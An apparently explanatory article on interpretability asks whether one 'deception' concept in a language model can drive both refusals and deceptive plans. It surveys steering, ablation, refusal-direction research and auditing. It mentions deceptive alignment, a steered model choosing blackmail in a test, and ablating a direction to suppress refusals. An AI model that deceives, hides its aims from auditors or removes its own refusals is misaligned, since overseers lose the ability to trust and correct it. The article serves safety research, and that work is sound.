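# When one internal concept serves both harm detection and goal pursuit in language models

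## Background: internal concepts and the choice between monitor and motive

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, turn text into long lists of numbers, do arithmetic on those lists and turn the result back into text. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers in the middle stand for. Over the past few years they have found patterns that correspond to concepts such as a famous bridge, a bug in a program, flattery and lying. A pattern for deception is harder to judge than one for a bridge, because a model needs the concept both to deceive and to notice deception and refuse to take part.

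Suppose a company asks a model to draft a letter to its investors that leaves out a failed safety test. An auditor monitoring the model's internals for dangerous tendencies sees a component labelled "deception" become strongly active before the model has written a word. The same activation could mean that the model has started to plan a misleading letter, or that it has recognised a request to deceive and is about to decline.

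### How researchers look inside a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, that passes through a stack of layers. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads the vector and adds its own output to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of everything earlier layers have contributed. In "the river bank", for example, an early layer can add the information that "river" is nearby to the vector for "bank", and a later layer can use that information to determine which kind of bank is meant. Individual neurons also add to the stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes each neuron's contribution as a fixed vector multiplied by how active the neuron is.

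A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text. These numbers form vectors. A vector of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on paper, and a vector of several thousand also has a direction, though nobody can picture it. Much interpretability work rests on the hypothesis that models store concepts as directions. A concept representation is a pattern in the activations, often a direction, that stands for a concept. If there is a direction for deception, the residual stream should have a larger component in that direction when the text is about a lie than when it is about the weather.

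Finding these directions is awkward, because a model seems to pack in more concepts than its vector has numbers, using directions that are almost at right angles to each other and therefore interfere only a little. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for unpicking the mixture. It is a small separate network that learns to rebuild an activation vector x as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

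x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a direction, and each f is the strength of that direction on the given token, which is never below zero. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and the total strength, and the second penalty pushes nearly all the f's to zero. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) fitted dictionaries of up to 34 million features to Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. One of the 34 million responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages.

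The autoencoder isn't told which concepts to look for, so a researcher or another language model labels each feature afterwards by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and writing a label that fits them. This matters for the investor letter because the label "deception" describes only the kind of text that activates the feature, not what the model then does.

With a probe, the researcher picks the concept first, gathers examples with and without it, and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart from the activations alone. The simplest version involves hardly any training. The researcher averages the activations on the examples with the concept, subtracts the average on the examples without it, and uses the difference as the direction to measure along. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes vectors for emotions such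 as frustration, which the company built by contrasting activations on stories whose characters feel the emotion.

SAEs and probes only read a model's activations, so researchers have to intervene on a representation to learn whether it affects the output. In steering, they add a direction to the activations or subtract it, then observe how the output changes. In the best-known example, Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest natural value, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

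Ablation does the opposite, removing a direction or component to see what depended on it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of informal lab notes, gives a small example that uses suppression instead of outright removal. The researchers asked a model for the colour of grass in one word, and it answered "Green". When they suppressed one feature that fires on the colour green, it answered "Red".

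The newest tools describe activations in sentences. An activation verbalizer is a copy of the language model trained to write a short description of what a single activation vector encodes. There is no correct description to compare this with, so a natural language autoencoder adds a second copy of the model, the activation reconstructor, which has to rebuild the vector from the description alone. A description counts as good if the rebuilt vector is close to the original. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an introduction for general readers, describes the pair as a round trip from activation to text and back.

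The standard illustration is a rhyming couplet whose first line ends "had to grab it". At the line break, before the model had written the second line, the description of its activations already mentioned a rabbit. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and the carrots to cheese. They ran the old and new descriptions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the vectors. The edit worked about half the time, and the couplet then usually ended in "mouse" or "house".

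These descriptions can be wrong. The one for the couplet also quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so the text doesn't have to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions usually get the theme right even when they invent the details, and they look for claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. Verbalizers are particularly likely to mislead auditors because they write whole sentences, whereas an SAE label is only a noun. An auditor who reads "the model is planning to mislead the investors" could take the question as settled, even though "planning" may be one of the invented details.

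### Monitor and motive

In both readings of the investor letter, the "deception" component is about deception. The readings differ over how the model uses that component, and the terms "monitor" and "motive" are best defined by this use.

A reader of a concept representation is any later part of the network whose output depends on it. The model uses the representation as a monitor when its readers detect something so that the model can avoid or refuse it. It uses the representation as a motive when its choices tend to bring about what the concept stands for. In the monitor case, the deception representation becomes more active, later layers respond to it, and the model declines to write the letter to investors or puts the failed test back into it. In the motive case, the same representation helps select the wording, and the model chooses a dishonest phrase over an equally smooth honest one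 because the dishonest phrase will leave investors with a false belief. "Motive" here describes which outcomes the model's choices favour and implies nothing about feelings or consciousness.

The refusal path is the route from a harm concept to declining or stopping, and the action path is the route from that concept to the choice of a plan or action. Many uses of the concept belong to neither path. For example, a model needs the concept of deception to summarise a spy novel, and Templeton and colleagues point out that a model might use a feature for harmful AI just to explain that its training was meant to make it harmless.

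The thesis to test is that a language model may use a single representation of deception both as a monitor, to detect deception, and as a motive, to pursue it. If so, evidence for one use does not rule out the other. Asking whether a deception feature is "really" a monitor or a motive assumes that it has only one use. People can use the same concept in both ways. For example, a fraud investigator who decides to commit fraud already has the concept of fraud.

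"At once" can have a weaker or a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, a single network contains both kinds of reader, so the representation contributes to a refusal in one conversation and to a plan in another. In the stronger sense, both kinds operate within a single response. The representation then pushes towards writing the deceptive letter and towards refusing to write it at the same time, and the outcome depends on which push is larger.

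The thesis could also be false. A model might have two representations that both fit the label "deception", one feeding refusals and the other feeding plans. The auditor could then answer their question by finding out which one is active. This is a serious possibility. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* notes describe two similar-looking features that both concerned desperation. One fed later features about describing a willingness to act, and the other fed features about acting on it. An auditor relying on the labels would have treated them as the same.

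### Representing, depending on and aiming at

Much of the confusion over "deception features" comes from failing to distinguish three claims about a model: that it represents deception, that its behaviour depends on that representation, and that it aims to deceive.

The claim that a model represents deception means that its activations contain a pattern that reliably accompanies deception in the text or the situation. SAEs, probes and verbalizers can all provide evidence about this claim. It is the least surprising of the three claims, since any model that can follow the plot of *Othello* presumably represents deception.

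To say that a model depends on a pattern is to claim that its behaviour would change if the pattern were different, so testing the claim takes an intervention. The grass example shows that a model can represent something without a particular answer depending on it. Besides the feature that changed the answer, the researchers had a second one that fired on the same token and responded to similar texts about green. Suppressing this second feature did not change the answer. It connected to later features for the numerical colour codes that programmers use, and when the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing it changed the answer to the code for blue. A claim that the model depends on a feature therefore has to specify which behaviour depends on it.

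A model aims at deception only if its choices also tend towards someone holding a false belief. A single misleading letter is weak evidence of this, since the model may have been following the company's instructions. A pattern across situations would be better evidence. For example, the model might find another equally misleading phrase when the auditor blocks the first, or still write the dishonest letter when an honest one would satisfy the company just as fully.

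A model's behaviour can depend on its deception representation without the model aiming to deceive, because a refusal to deceive depends on that representation too. If an auditor ablates the representation and the model's behaviour changes, the auditor learns only that some part of the model uses it. How the behaviour changes can show whether that part was steering the model towards deception or away from it. Even if the model becomes more honest, it may have been carrying out an order to deceive rather than pursuing deception itself. A model could also aim to mislead people through a representation that the auditor's tools have missed, so an inactive "deception" feature does not rule out that aim.

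Templeton and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2024, between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying". Their list has no separate category for what the model aims to do, so a model playing a liar in a user's murder mystery would count as "actually lying" without aiming to deceive anybody.

### Why auditors have to choose a reading

Developers now make these judgements routinely. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic scanned activations on training transcripts for features tied to deception and other worrying concepts, and reported examples in the system card. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 described an automated investigator, itself a Claude model, that reads transcripts using a natural language autoencoder, and a five-point rating of how informative the decoded internal state is about the model's motivations,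 regardless of its outward behaviour. Developers do this partly because reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a weaker alternative. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that more of a model's thinking now happens outside its written reasoning, so reading that reasoning may catch fewer problems than it used to.

A developer who mistakes a monitor for a motive may try to train the representation away and lose some of the refusals that depended on it. The opposite mistake may lead a developer to release a model that misleads its users, because the developer was reassured by a signal that should have prompted a closer look. If one representation serves both uses, removing it could do both good and harm.

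The scoring of these readings has begun to reflect part of the problem. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) quotes the ten-point scale from the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Scores of 2 to 5 cover weak evidence, or a state that is present but unconnected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more means that the readings tie the state to a concrete choice. This is close to the distinction between representing a concept and depending on it, although a judge model assigns the score by assessing what an investigator found, which is a weaker test than ablation. cheema's complaint, which also applies to deception, is that the card gives little idea of how much the model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, or in which direction.

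## How one concept can feed two circuits

In the example of the letter to investors, an early layer might add a deception direction to the residual stream as it processes the company's request. Every later layer can respond to that direction without using it up. Any number of components can therefore depend on it, and they can push the model in different ways.

### One direction and its readers

Let c be the concept direction, with length one, and let a be the strength with which the early layer adds it. The residual stream at that token is then

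x = a·c + everything else

Each reader i has its own vector of input weights, wᵢ, with one weight for every number in the stream. The reader multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, an operation called the dot product. The concept contributes this much to the total:

input to reader i from the concept = a × (wᵢ · c)

The strength a is the same for every reader, but wᵢ · c varies. More deception raises a reader's input when wᵢ · c is positive, lowers it when wᵢ · c is negative, and leaves it unchanged when wᵢ · c is zero.

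Most components that read a concept also have a threshold. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, a forum post about rebuilding the small model GPT-2 from interpretable parts, nuppal (2026) computes a feature's activation as max(0, x·e + k), where e is the direction the feature reads and k is a constant that sets how large the input must be before the feature responds. A separate write direction determines what the feature contributes. Two components that read the same concept can therefore differ in sign, threshold and what they write, and an auditor who looks only at the concept representation will not see these differences.

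Unlike the formula, real models rescale the stream before each layer reads it, so a reader's input depends on how large a is relative to everything else in the stream. The formula also assumes that c means the same thing at different depths. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, tested something close to this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. So a planning reader in a middle layer and a refusal reader in a later one could plausibly share a direction.

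Some directions seem to influence an unusually large number of a model's components. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic's interpretability team, introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each word in the vocabulary, it finds the direction that on average makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. In the middle layers, the blocks of neurons amplify these directions roughly ten times as strongly as random ones. If a model represented deception along one of these directions, many components could use it.

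### An invented example with two paths

The numbers below are invented and describe no real model. Suppose two readers of the deception concept feed a single score for writing the misleading letter:

score for acting = −1 + a − 3·max(0, a − 2)

The −1 is a baseline against acting. The middle term, a, is the action path, which adds one point for each point of concept strength. The last term, the refusal path, is zero until a passes 2, then subtracts three points for each further point of concept strength. The model acts when the score is above 0.

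| Concept strength a | Action path | Refusal path | Score | Does the model act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | No |
| 1.5 | +1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 2 | +2 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 2.5 | +2.5 | −1.5 | 0 | No |
| 4 | +4 | −6 | −3 | No |

The model writes the misleading letter only when the concept's strength, a, is between 1 and 2.5. Suppose the company's request produces a strength of 2. An auditor who removes the concept sees the model stop and concludes that the concept was driving the deception. Another auditor doubles the strength to 4, also sees the model stop, and concludes that the concept guards against deception. Each has found only one of the two paths. At 0, the model stops because neither path contributes and only the baseline remains, while at 4 it stops because both paths are active and the refusal path outweighs the other.

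Partial suppression is riskier than either of these. If a more blatant request produces a strength of 4, the model refuses. If a developer then halves the concept's strength to make the model safer, it drops to 2, which has the highest score in the table, and the model writes the letter. Steering has produced a similar rise and fall in a real model.

The example assumes that a larger *a* means more deception, but that assumption can fail. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered towards their own task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one. Hewitt optimised these vectors to have these effects, so they show what later layers can do with a direction, but it is less clear how much they show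 about concepts the model forms itself. Hewitt rejects this objection, arguing that nobody has defined what would make the usual vectors more natural. Either way, a strength far outside the normal range may not affect the rest of the model as "a lot of deception" would.

Context matters as well. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measure how a small push v along a direction changes the probability of the tokens that express a concept. They split the effect into three factors:

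effect ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv)

J describes how small changes to the current activation alter the model's output scores, and r marks the tokens that express the concept. The spread σ and the correlation are weighted by the model's current next-token probabilities. The first factor is large if pushing the activation along the concept's direction changes the output at all. The second is large if the context leaves room for the concept's tokens to become more likely, and the correlation is positive if the push favours those tokens over others. Across four model families and 50 concepts, a low first factor cut the effect by 84% and a low second factor by 95%. A low correlation could even reverse the effect, so that the push suppressed the concept. This complicates the search for a refusal path, because steering towards deception could make a model less deceptive in some contexts without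 involving any dedicated refusal reader.

### Three possible layouts

So far we have treated the deception concept as a single direction. A model could also represent it with several directions, or have two separate representations that a researcher's tool fails to distinguish.

When two readers share one direction, both take their input from c. Once both are past their thresholds, any change to a changes both uses. No edit to the representation can separate the two uses, so a researcher would have to change one reader's input without changing the other's.

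The best evidence that models use this layout comes from experiments on harmless concepts. *A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026), a general account of the J-lens research, describes four prompts asking for France's capital, language, continent and currency. In all four, the researchers made the same edit, replacing the J-lens direction for France with the one for China, and Claude answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. Anthropic argues that a single edit could not have changed more than one of the answers if each type of question used its own copy of "France". In a larger test covering countries, months, animals and number words, the correct new answer ranked first after the swap in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the swap's strength. Failures were concentrated in trials where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens.

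The simplest explanation for the four answers is that several circuits read one representation, but the model could still have separate copies of "France". The J-lens finds each direction by averaging over many contexts, so it could blend several copies into one direction, and a swap along that direction would alter them all.

In the subspace layout, the concept occupies a small group of directions, and each reader uses a different part of the group. Deception might include directions for a false belief, a victim and a broken rule. A refusal reader could respond mostly to the victim, while a planning reader responds mostly to the false belief. If a researcher transplants more and more of these directions from one prompt to another, one use should stop changing while the other keeps changing. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found this pattern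 in the open model OLMo-3. The two uses in that study were refusing a request and judging it morally, neither of which is an action path.

Finally, the model may have two directions, p for planning deception and q for recognising it, that a tool has merged into one. Suppose p and q are at right angles but are both active in nearly every deceptive example a researcher collects. Averaging those examples and subtracting the average of the honest ones gives roughly p + q. Steering along p + q affects both planning and recognition, just as steering along a single shared direction would, so this test can't distinguish the two layouts. The researcher has to find text where only one direction is active, or remove p and check whether the model still refuses.

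| Layout | Changing the direction labelled "deception" | Making finer edits |
|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | Both uses change | No edit to the representation separates the uses |
| Shared subspace, different slices | Both uses change, perhaps by different amounts | Some directions matter mainly to one reader |
| Two directions merged by a tool | Both uses change | Removing one direction leaves the other use intact |

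A tool could easily merge the two similar-looking desperation features in Anthropic's lab notes. When the researchers steered Claude Haiku 4.5 with each feature in a scenario that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, only one of them made it do so. The notes also report a broader test on ten groups of lookalike features, where only one feature in each group affected a given prompt. The researchers asked another Claude model to pick out that feature. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5, the model scored 0.457 when it saw only the text that activates each feature, and 0.381 when it also saw which later features each one feeds. The extra information helped, but the model was still often wrong.

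### Shared use and polysemanticity

In shared use, one concept is used for two purposes. For example, a deception representation that feeds both a plan and a refusal is about deception in both cases. Shared use is easy to confuse with polysemanticity, an older problem in interpretability, in which one unit responds to unrelated concepts. The most famous example, which Cammarata revisits in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

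The difference affects what an auditor should do. Sparse autoencoders are used because a better decomposition can separate unrelated concepts, such as cats and cars, that share a component. But if the component represents deception and two circuits read it, even a perfect decomposition will return a single deception feature, so the auditor will have to examine the circuits downstream.

Polysemanticity may also be less common than it seemed. Shone and Dunlap look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist, so its output is consistent even though its inputs look unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts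 at once about 1% of the time or less. A shared deception concept differs from the "John" neuron because it has one kind of content but several effects.

The boundary depends partly on what counts as one concept. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They instead describe neurons by their computational roles, tracing what drives each neuron and how later neurons use its output. In the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the rest. This is only weak evidence against shared use, because a neuron's single role might be to add "deception" to the residual stream, and the later neurons that use it could still determine whether the model plots or refuses.

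### Why training might reuse a concept

A model trained to turn down deceptive requests needs some internal signal that separates them from honest ones. Pretraining on ordinary text has probably supplied one already, since novels, court reports and online arguments are hard to predict without some idea of who is lying to whom. Post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can then either build another deception detector or add a circuit that uses the existing concept. The second option takes a smaller change to the weights, so gradient descent, which improves a model by many small adjustments, should tend to find it first.

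Some evidence suggests that post-training works this way. In their companion piece on safety applications, Shone and Dunlap compare the same neurons before and after fine-tuning and conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions from pretraining. This is also consistent with Reblitz-Richardson's results, in which moral concepts form in pretraining and post-training builds the refusal mechanism mostly from scratch. The older action path may stay in place. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) was motivated by earlier findings that alignment training bypasses the mechanism for toxic text without removing it.

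They reasoned that if the mechanism is so hard to remove, it might be better to give the model a clearer concept of toxicity from the start. They trained Olmo-1B models, which have about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of cleaned web text from the C4 dataset, plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestricted and often abusive discussion. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data, in steps of five percentage points. Each mixture was used for two training runs.

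Researchers tested whether the concept had become clearer by training probes on the models' attention heads, which move information between tokens. They used 8,960 texts that people had rated as toxic or not. The probes were on average about 0.7 to 1.2 points more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the one trained on clean data. The larger change was an increase in the number of heads that separated toxic from harmless text very well.

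The researchers then steered the 30 most accurate heads away from toxicity while the models generated text. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on the Toxigen prompts, with the loss on ordinary text in brackets. A higher loss means the intervention did more damage to the model's general ability.

| Steering | Clean data only | 10% 4chan data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 (2.60) | 49.50 (2.62) |
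| Weak | 36.30 (2.63) | 16.25 (2.65) |
| Medium | 28.31 (2.72) | 8.19 (2.85) |
| Strong | 19.82 (2.88) | 2.63 (3.23) |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. With even weak steering, it became far less toxic than the clean model, at almost the same loss. The benefit shrank when 4chan made up more than 10% of the data, although the steered models were still less toxic than the clean one. The 4chan data also helped with other forms of control. After DPO, a common method that trains on preferences between answers, the Toxigen score was 38.86 for the clean model and 27.45 for the model with 10% 4chan data. The difference was much smaller after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with scores of 39.27 and 37.62.

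Comparing the models at the same steering strength slightly overstates the benefit of training on 4chan data, because strong steering did more damage to the model trained on it. A fairer comparison is between that model under medium steering and the clean model under strong steering, because their losses are close. The 4chan-trained model is still much less toxic on Toxigen, scoring 8.19 against 19.82, but it has no advantage on Real Toxicity Prompts, where it scores 14.28 against 13.33.

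Li and colleagues chose which attention heads to steer by how well a probe could detect toxic text from them. Steering those heads changed how much toxic text the model wrote. Detection and production therefore draw on overlapping parts of the model. But the detector was the researchers' probe, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's own refusals would use the same representation. It does suggest that a better-formed concept can make a model both more prone to a behaviour and easier to steer away from it.

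### Why training might separate the uses

If one direction feeds both paths, a training step that strengthens the concept to improve refusals also strengthens the input to the action path. In the invented example, raising a from 1.5 to 2 makes the model more likely to write the misleading letter. Training could counter this while keeping the concept shared, by weakening the action reader or lowering the refusal reader's threshold. It could also split the concept into one direction for requests to deceive and another for the model's own deception.

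A toy experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that more training data would make a split easier. They trained tiny transformers to represent 12 features in a stream of only four numbers, so the features had to overlap. They measured each feature's overlap as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other feature's. Groups of features that were rare in the training data had high overlap, which fell as the researchers added data. If the same holds for varieties of deception, a model trained on many refusals and many schemes would be more likely to give each its own direction. This is a guess based on a very small network, but it suggests that separation would increase as developers scale up post-training.

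Practice may also separate the uses of a concept. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes eight passages in languages the model could easily recognise. In one of them, the researchers swapped the J-lens direction for Spanish with the one for French. When asked which language the passage was in, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. Continuing the text also requires information about its language, so the model must get that information by a route the swap didn't affect. The experiment can't show that practice created this route, though continuing text is what the model has practised most. A well-practised refusal might bypass the J-lens directions in the same way, just as Anthropic's team accepts that a well-practised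 misaligned behaviour might.

### Pointers and pushmi-pullyu representations

The idea that a goal can use a concept from elsewhere in a mind predates the experiments. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve an objective. It calls the objective that training rewards the base objective. Its section on deceptive alignment distinguishes two ways for the base objective to get into such a model. Training can build it into the model's own objective, or the model can learn about it as a fact about the world.

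Once a model has learned what training rewards (the base objective), its own objective may come to point at that part of its world model. The model then pursues the base objective without storing a second definition of it. Alternatively, its own objective may stay different, and the model may use what it has learned about the base objective to behave well during training and protect its real aim. Both models represent the base objective, perhaps identically, but the rest of each model uses that representation differently.

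Such a pointer is a reader in the sense of the formula above. If the world model already has a concept of deception, an objective can use that concept instead of needing its own, whether it favours deception or opposes it. Copying the concept would be wasteful, which is another reason to expect sharing. Hubinger and colleagues were writing about systems that search over plans. It is unclear how far today's language models do this, but the reader formula applies either way.

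The philosopher Ruth Millikan described a different kind of double use in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995). When a hen calls her chicks to food, she uses one call to tell them where it is and to get them to come and eat. Millikan argued that such representations are more basic than pure descriptions or pure commands. A chick can act on the hen's call directly, but if it had only a description of where the food is, it would also need a goal and a way to combine the two.

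The hen's call both describes where the food is and directs the chicks to it, so moving the food changes both the description and the direction. The shared deception concept in the score example only registers that deception is at issue. Two circuits read that concept, and one makes the misleading letter more likely while the other makes it less likely. A language model could contain both kinds of state. A late feature that registers a harmful request and directly makes a refusal more likely would resemble the hen's call, and nobody could remove its directive role without also removing its descriptive one. When two circuits read the concept, a researcher who blocked only the planning circuit's input could stop the misleading letter and still leave the model able to recognise the request and refuse it.

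## How refusal reads the harm concept

When a model declines to write the misleading letter to investors, something inside it has to connect the content of the request to the words "I'm sorry". Researchers know more about this refusal path than about any other use of a harm concept, partly because refusals are easy to produce and count. Most of their experiments test harmful requests in general, such as those for help with theft or weapons, so the results are only indirect evidence about deception.

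### The refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that controls refusal in open chat models. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, they suppressed refusals of harmful requests by ablating the direction and made models refuse harmless requests by adding it.

The refusal direction was easy to mistake for the model's concept of harm. As Reblitz-Richardson describes the method, Arditi's team took the difference in average activations between harmful and harmless requests, which is also how a researcher would look for a harm concept. But a well-trained chat model refuses nearly all the harmful requests in such a collection and accepts nearly all the harmless ones, so this method can't distinguish a representation of harm from a representation of the coming refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues note in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal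 Separately* (2025) that researchers often assumed the direction also represented harm and used it to detect harmful requests.

The word "single" also needs some qualification, because Wollschläger and colleagues, in later work cited in *Minionese*, found families of directions that can each control refusal.

Whether the refusal direction is the harm concept matters to an auditor. If it is, an inactive refusal direction means the model did not represent the letter as harmful. If it isn't, the model may have represented the letter as deceptive and written it anyway.

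### Judging a request harmful and declining it

Zhao and colleagues looked for the difference by comparing activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last token before the reply, in versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. In a chat prompt, a few formatting tokens follow the instruction and mark where the reply should begin.

To distinguish harm from refusal, researchers collected harmful requests that the models had accepted and harmless ones that the models had refused. At the last token of the instruction, activations grouped by harm, so the accepted harmful requests resembled other harmful requests. At the last token before the reply, activations grouped by the coming response, and the same requests resembled harmless ones that the model had also accepted.

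The forum version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* gives another possible explanation for this grouping. The later token might still represent harm, but incorrectly. The model would then accept a harmful request because, by that token, it has misjudged the request's harmfulness.

Researchers computed a harm direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction just before the reply. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so ordinary steering couldn't distinguish the two.

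Their solution, the reply-inversion test, changes which word a judgment of harm should produce. The researchers first state what the user wants, such as to make a cake. They then ask whether the request could cause harm, and tell the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. In ordinary conversation, a model that judges a request harmful tends to produce words of refusal. Here the same judgment should produce "Certainly", which normally opens a helpful reply. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the test with these results:

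| Request in the question | No steering | Harm direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | "Certainly", when added | "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | "No", when subtracted | "No" |

With the harmless request, adding the harm direction changes the model's answer about harm, while adding the refusal direction does not. The difference is even clearer with the harmful request, where adding the refusal direction changes the answer from "Certainly" to "No", so the model classifies a dangerous request as safe. The refusal direction therefore can't simply be increasing the harm the model detects, since that should keep the answer at "Certainly".

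"No" is arguably not a refusal here, since the model is answering the question, not declining to answer it. The refusal direction may have more to do with negative words than with declining. "Refusal direction" would then be a loose name, but the harm direction still changes the model's judgment in a way the refusal direction does not.

The test gave mixed results on other models. Reblitz-Richardson used the harm direction to flip 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it flipped 23% at first, but none in a stricter rerun that matched the size of the push and compared it with a random direction. The causal evidence is therefore good for some models and doubtful for at least one.

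Other evidence also suggests that recognising harmful requests doesn't depend on refusing them. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) could separate harmful from harmless requests along a direction in all 12 models tested, including base models, which had not yet gone through post-training, and models altered to stop refusing. Zhao and colleagues turned the harm signal into a detector called Latent Guard. When applied to Qwen2, it detected 75% of harmful requests disguised by persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to screen requests.

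### A low cosine does not mean independence

Refusal may depend heavily on the harm concept even though the cosine is only 0.1. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports a similarly low cosine in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which the team first took to mean that refusal used a separate feature. They withdrew that conclusion because the prompts included harmless requests with frightening words, which the model wrongly refused, and these had lowered the cosine. When the team varied harm and frightening words independently, refusal mostly followed harm. Removing the frightening words from harmful requests left the refusal rate at 100%.

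Even when measured correctly, a low cosine similarity between the harm direction and a refusal circuit's output can mislead, because a circuit can read one direction and write another. The refusal circuit could depend entirely on the harm direction and still write its output orthogonal to it.

Multilingual models often refuse a harmful request in English and then comply with the same request in Hindi or Tamil. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) found that Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages, recognizes the harm in the Indian languages too, so a failure to detect it doesn't explain the difference. They computed a harm direction for English and for each of five Indian languages, and in a middle layer the English direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the others.

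They then compared activations in responses that refuse and responses that comply. The difference that produces the refusal was nearly at right angles to the harm direction, with a cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer, although it reached 0.15 for one language taken separately. This difference was small in the middle layers, where the harm signal was clearest, and very large in the last layers.

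The harm direction caused refusals. When the researchers added it at every step of generation, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4% of the harmless ones. A random direction of the same size produced refusals in about 13% of the harmful cases. Adding the harm direction for just one pass through the network did not increase refusals, because its effect on refusal words faded within about two layers. In this model, recognising harm seems to lead to refusal gradually, as the model writes its reasoning and reply.

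The late stages of the path also differ between languages. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many specialised sub-networks called experts. The experts most associated with harm overlapped considerably between English and the Indian languages in the middle layer (0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1), but hardly at all in the last layer (0.03). This evidence is correlational, but it suggests that a harm concept common to all six languages may feed different components in each, which could explain why refusal fails in one language and works in another.

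Kompella and Mahajan's attribution analysis also found that, in the last layer, the experts pushed towards refusal and the attention block pushed against it almost as hard. Halving the attention block's output restored refusal for 54% of the harmful requests the model had been answering, with little loss of fluency. This resembles the invented score for the investor letter, in which a refusal path and an action path compete within one response. But nobody has shown that the opposing attention reads the harm direction, let alone that it favours harm, so it would be a mistake to call it an action path. The researchers found a similar opposition in an unrelated model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, but tested the gradual effect of steering only in Sarvam-30B.

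### What refusal leaves out

If refusal depends on recognising harm, it might also draw on everything else the model knows about right and wrong. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in Ai2's OLMo-3-7B, which has public snapshots from different stages of training.

To locate the model's moral knowledge, Reblitz-Richardson first took the difference in average activations between moral and neutral passages, using everyday stories, fables and short first-person statements. In a typical pair, one person returns the extra change a cashier gave her by mistake, and another counts her change. The three resulting directions span what Reblitz-Richardson calls the moral subspace.

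This subspace formed early. After 1,000 training steps, its cosine similarity to its fully trained form was already 0.869, and by the end of pretraining it was 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, and later training didn't rotate it further.

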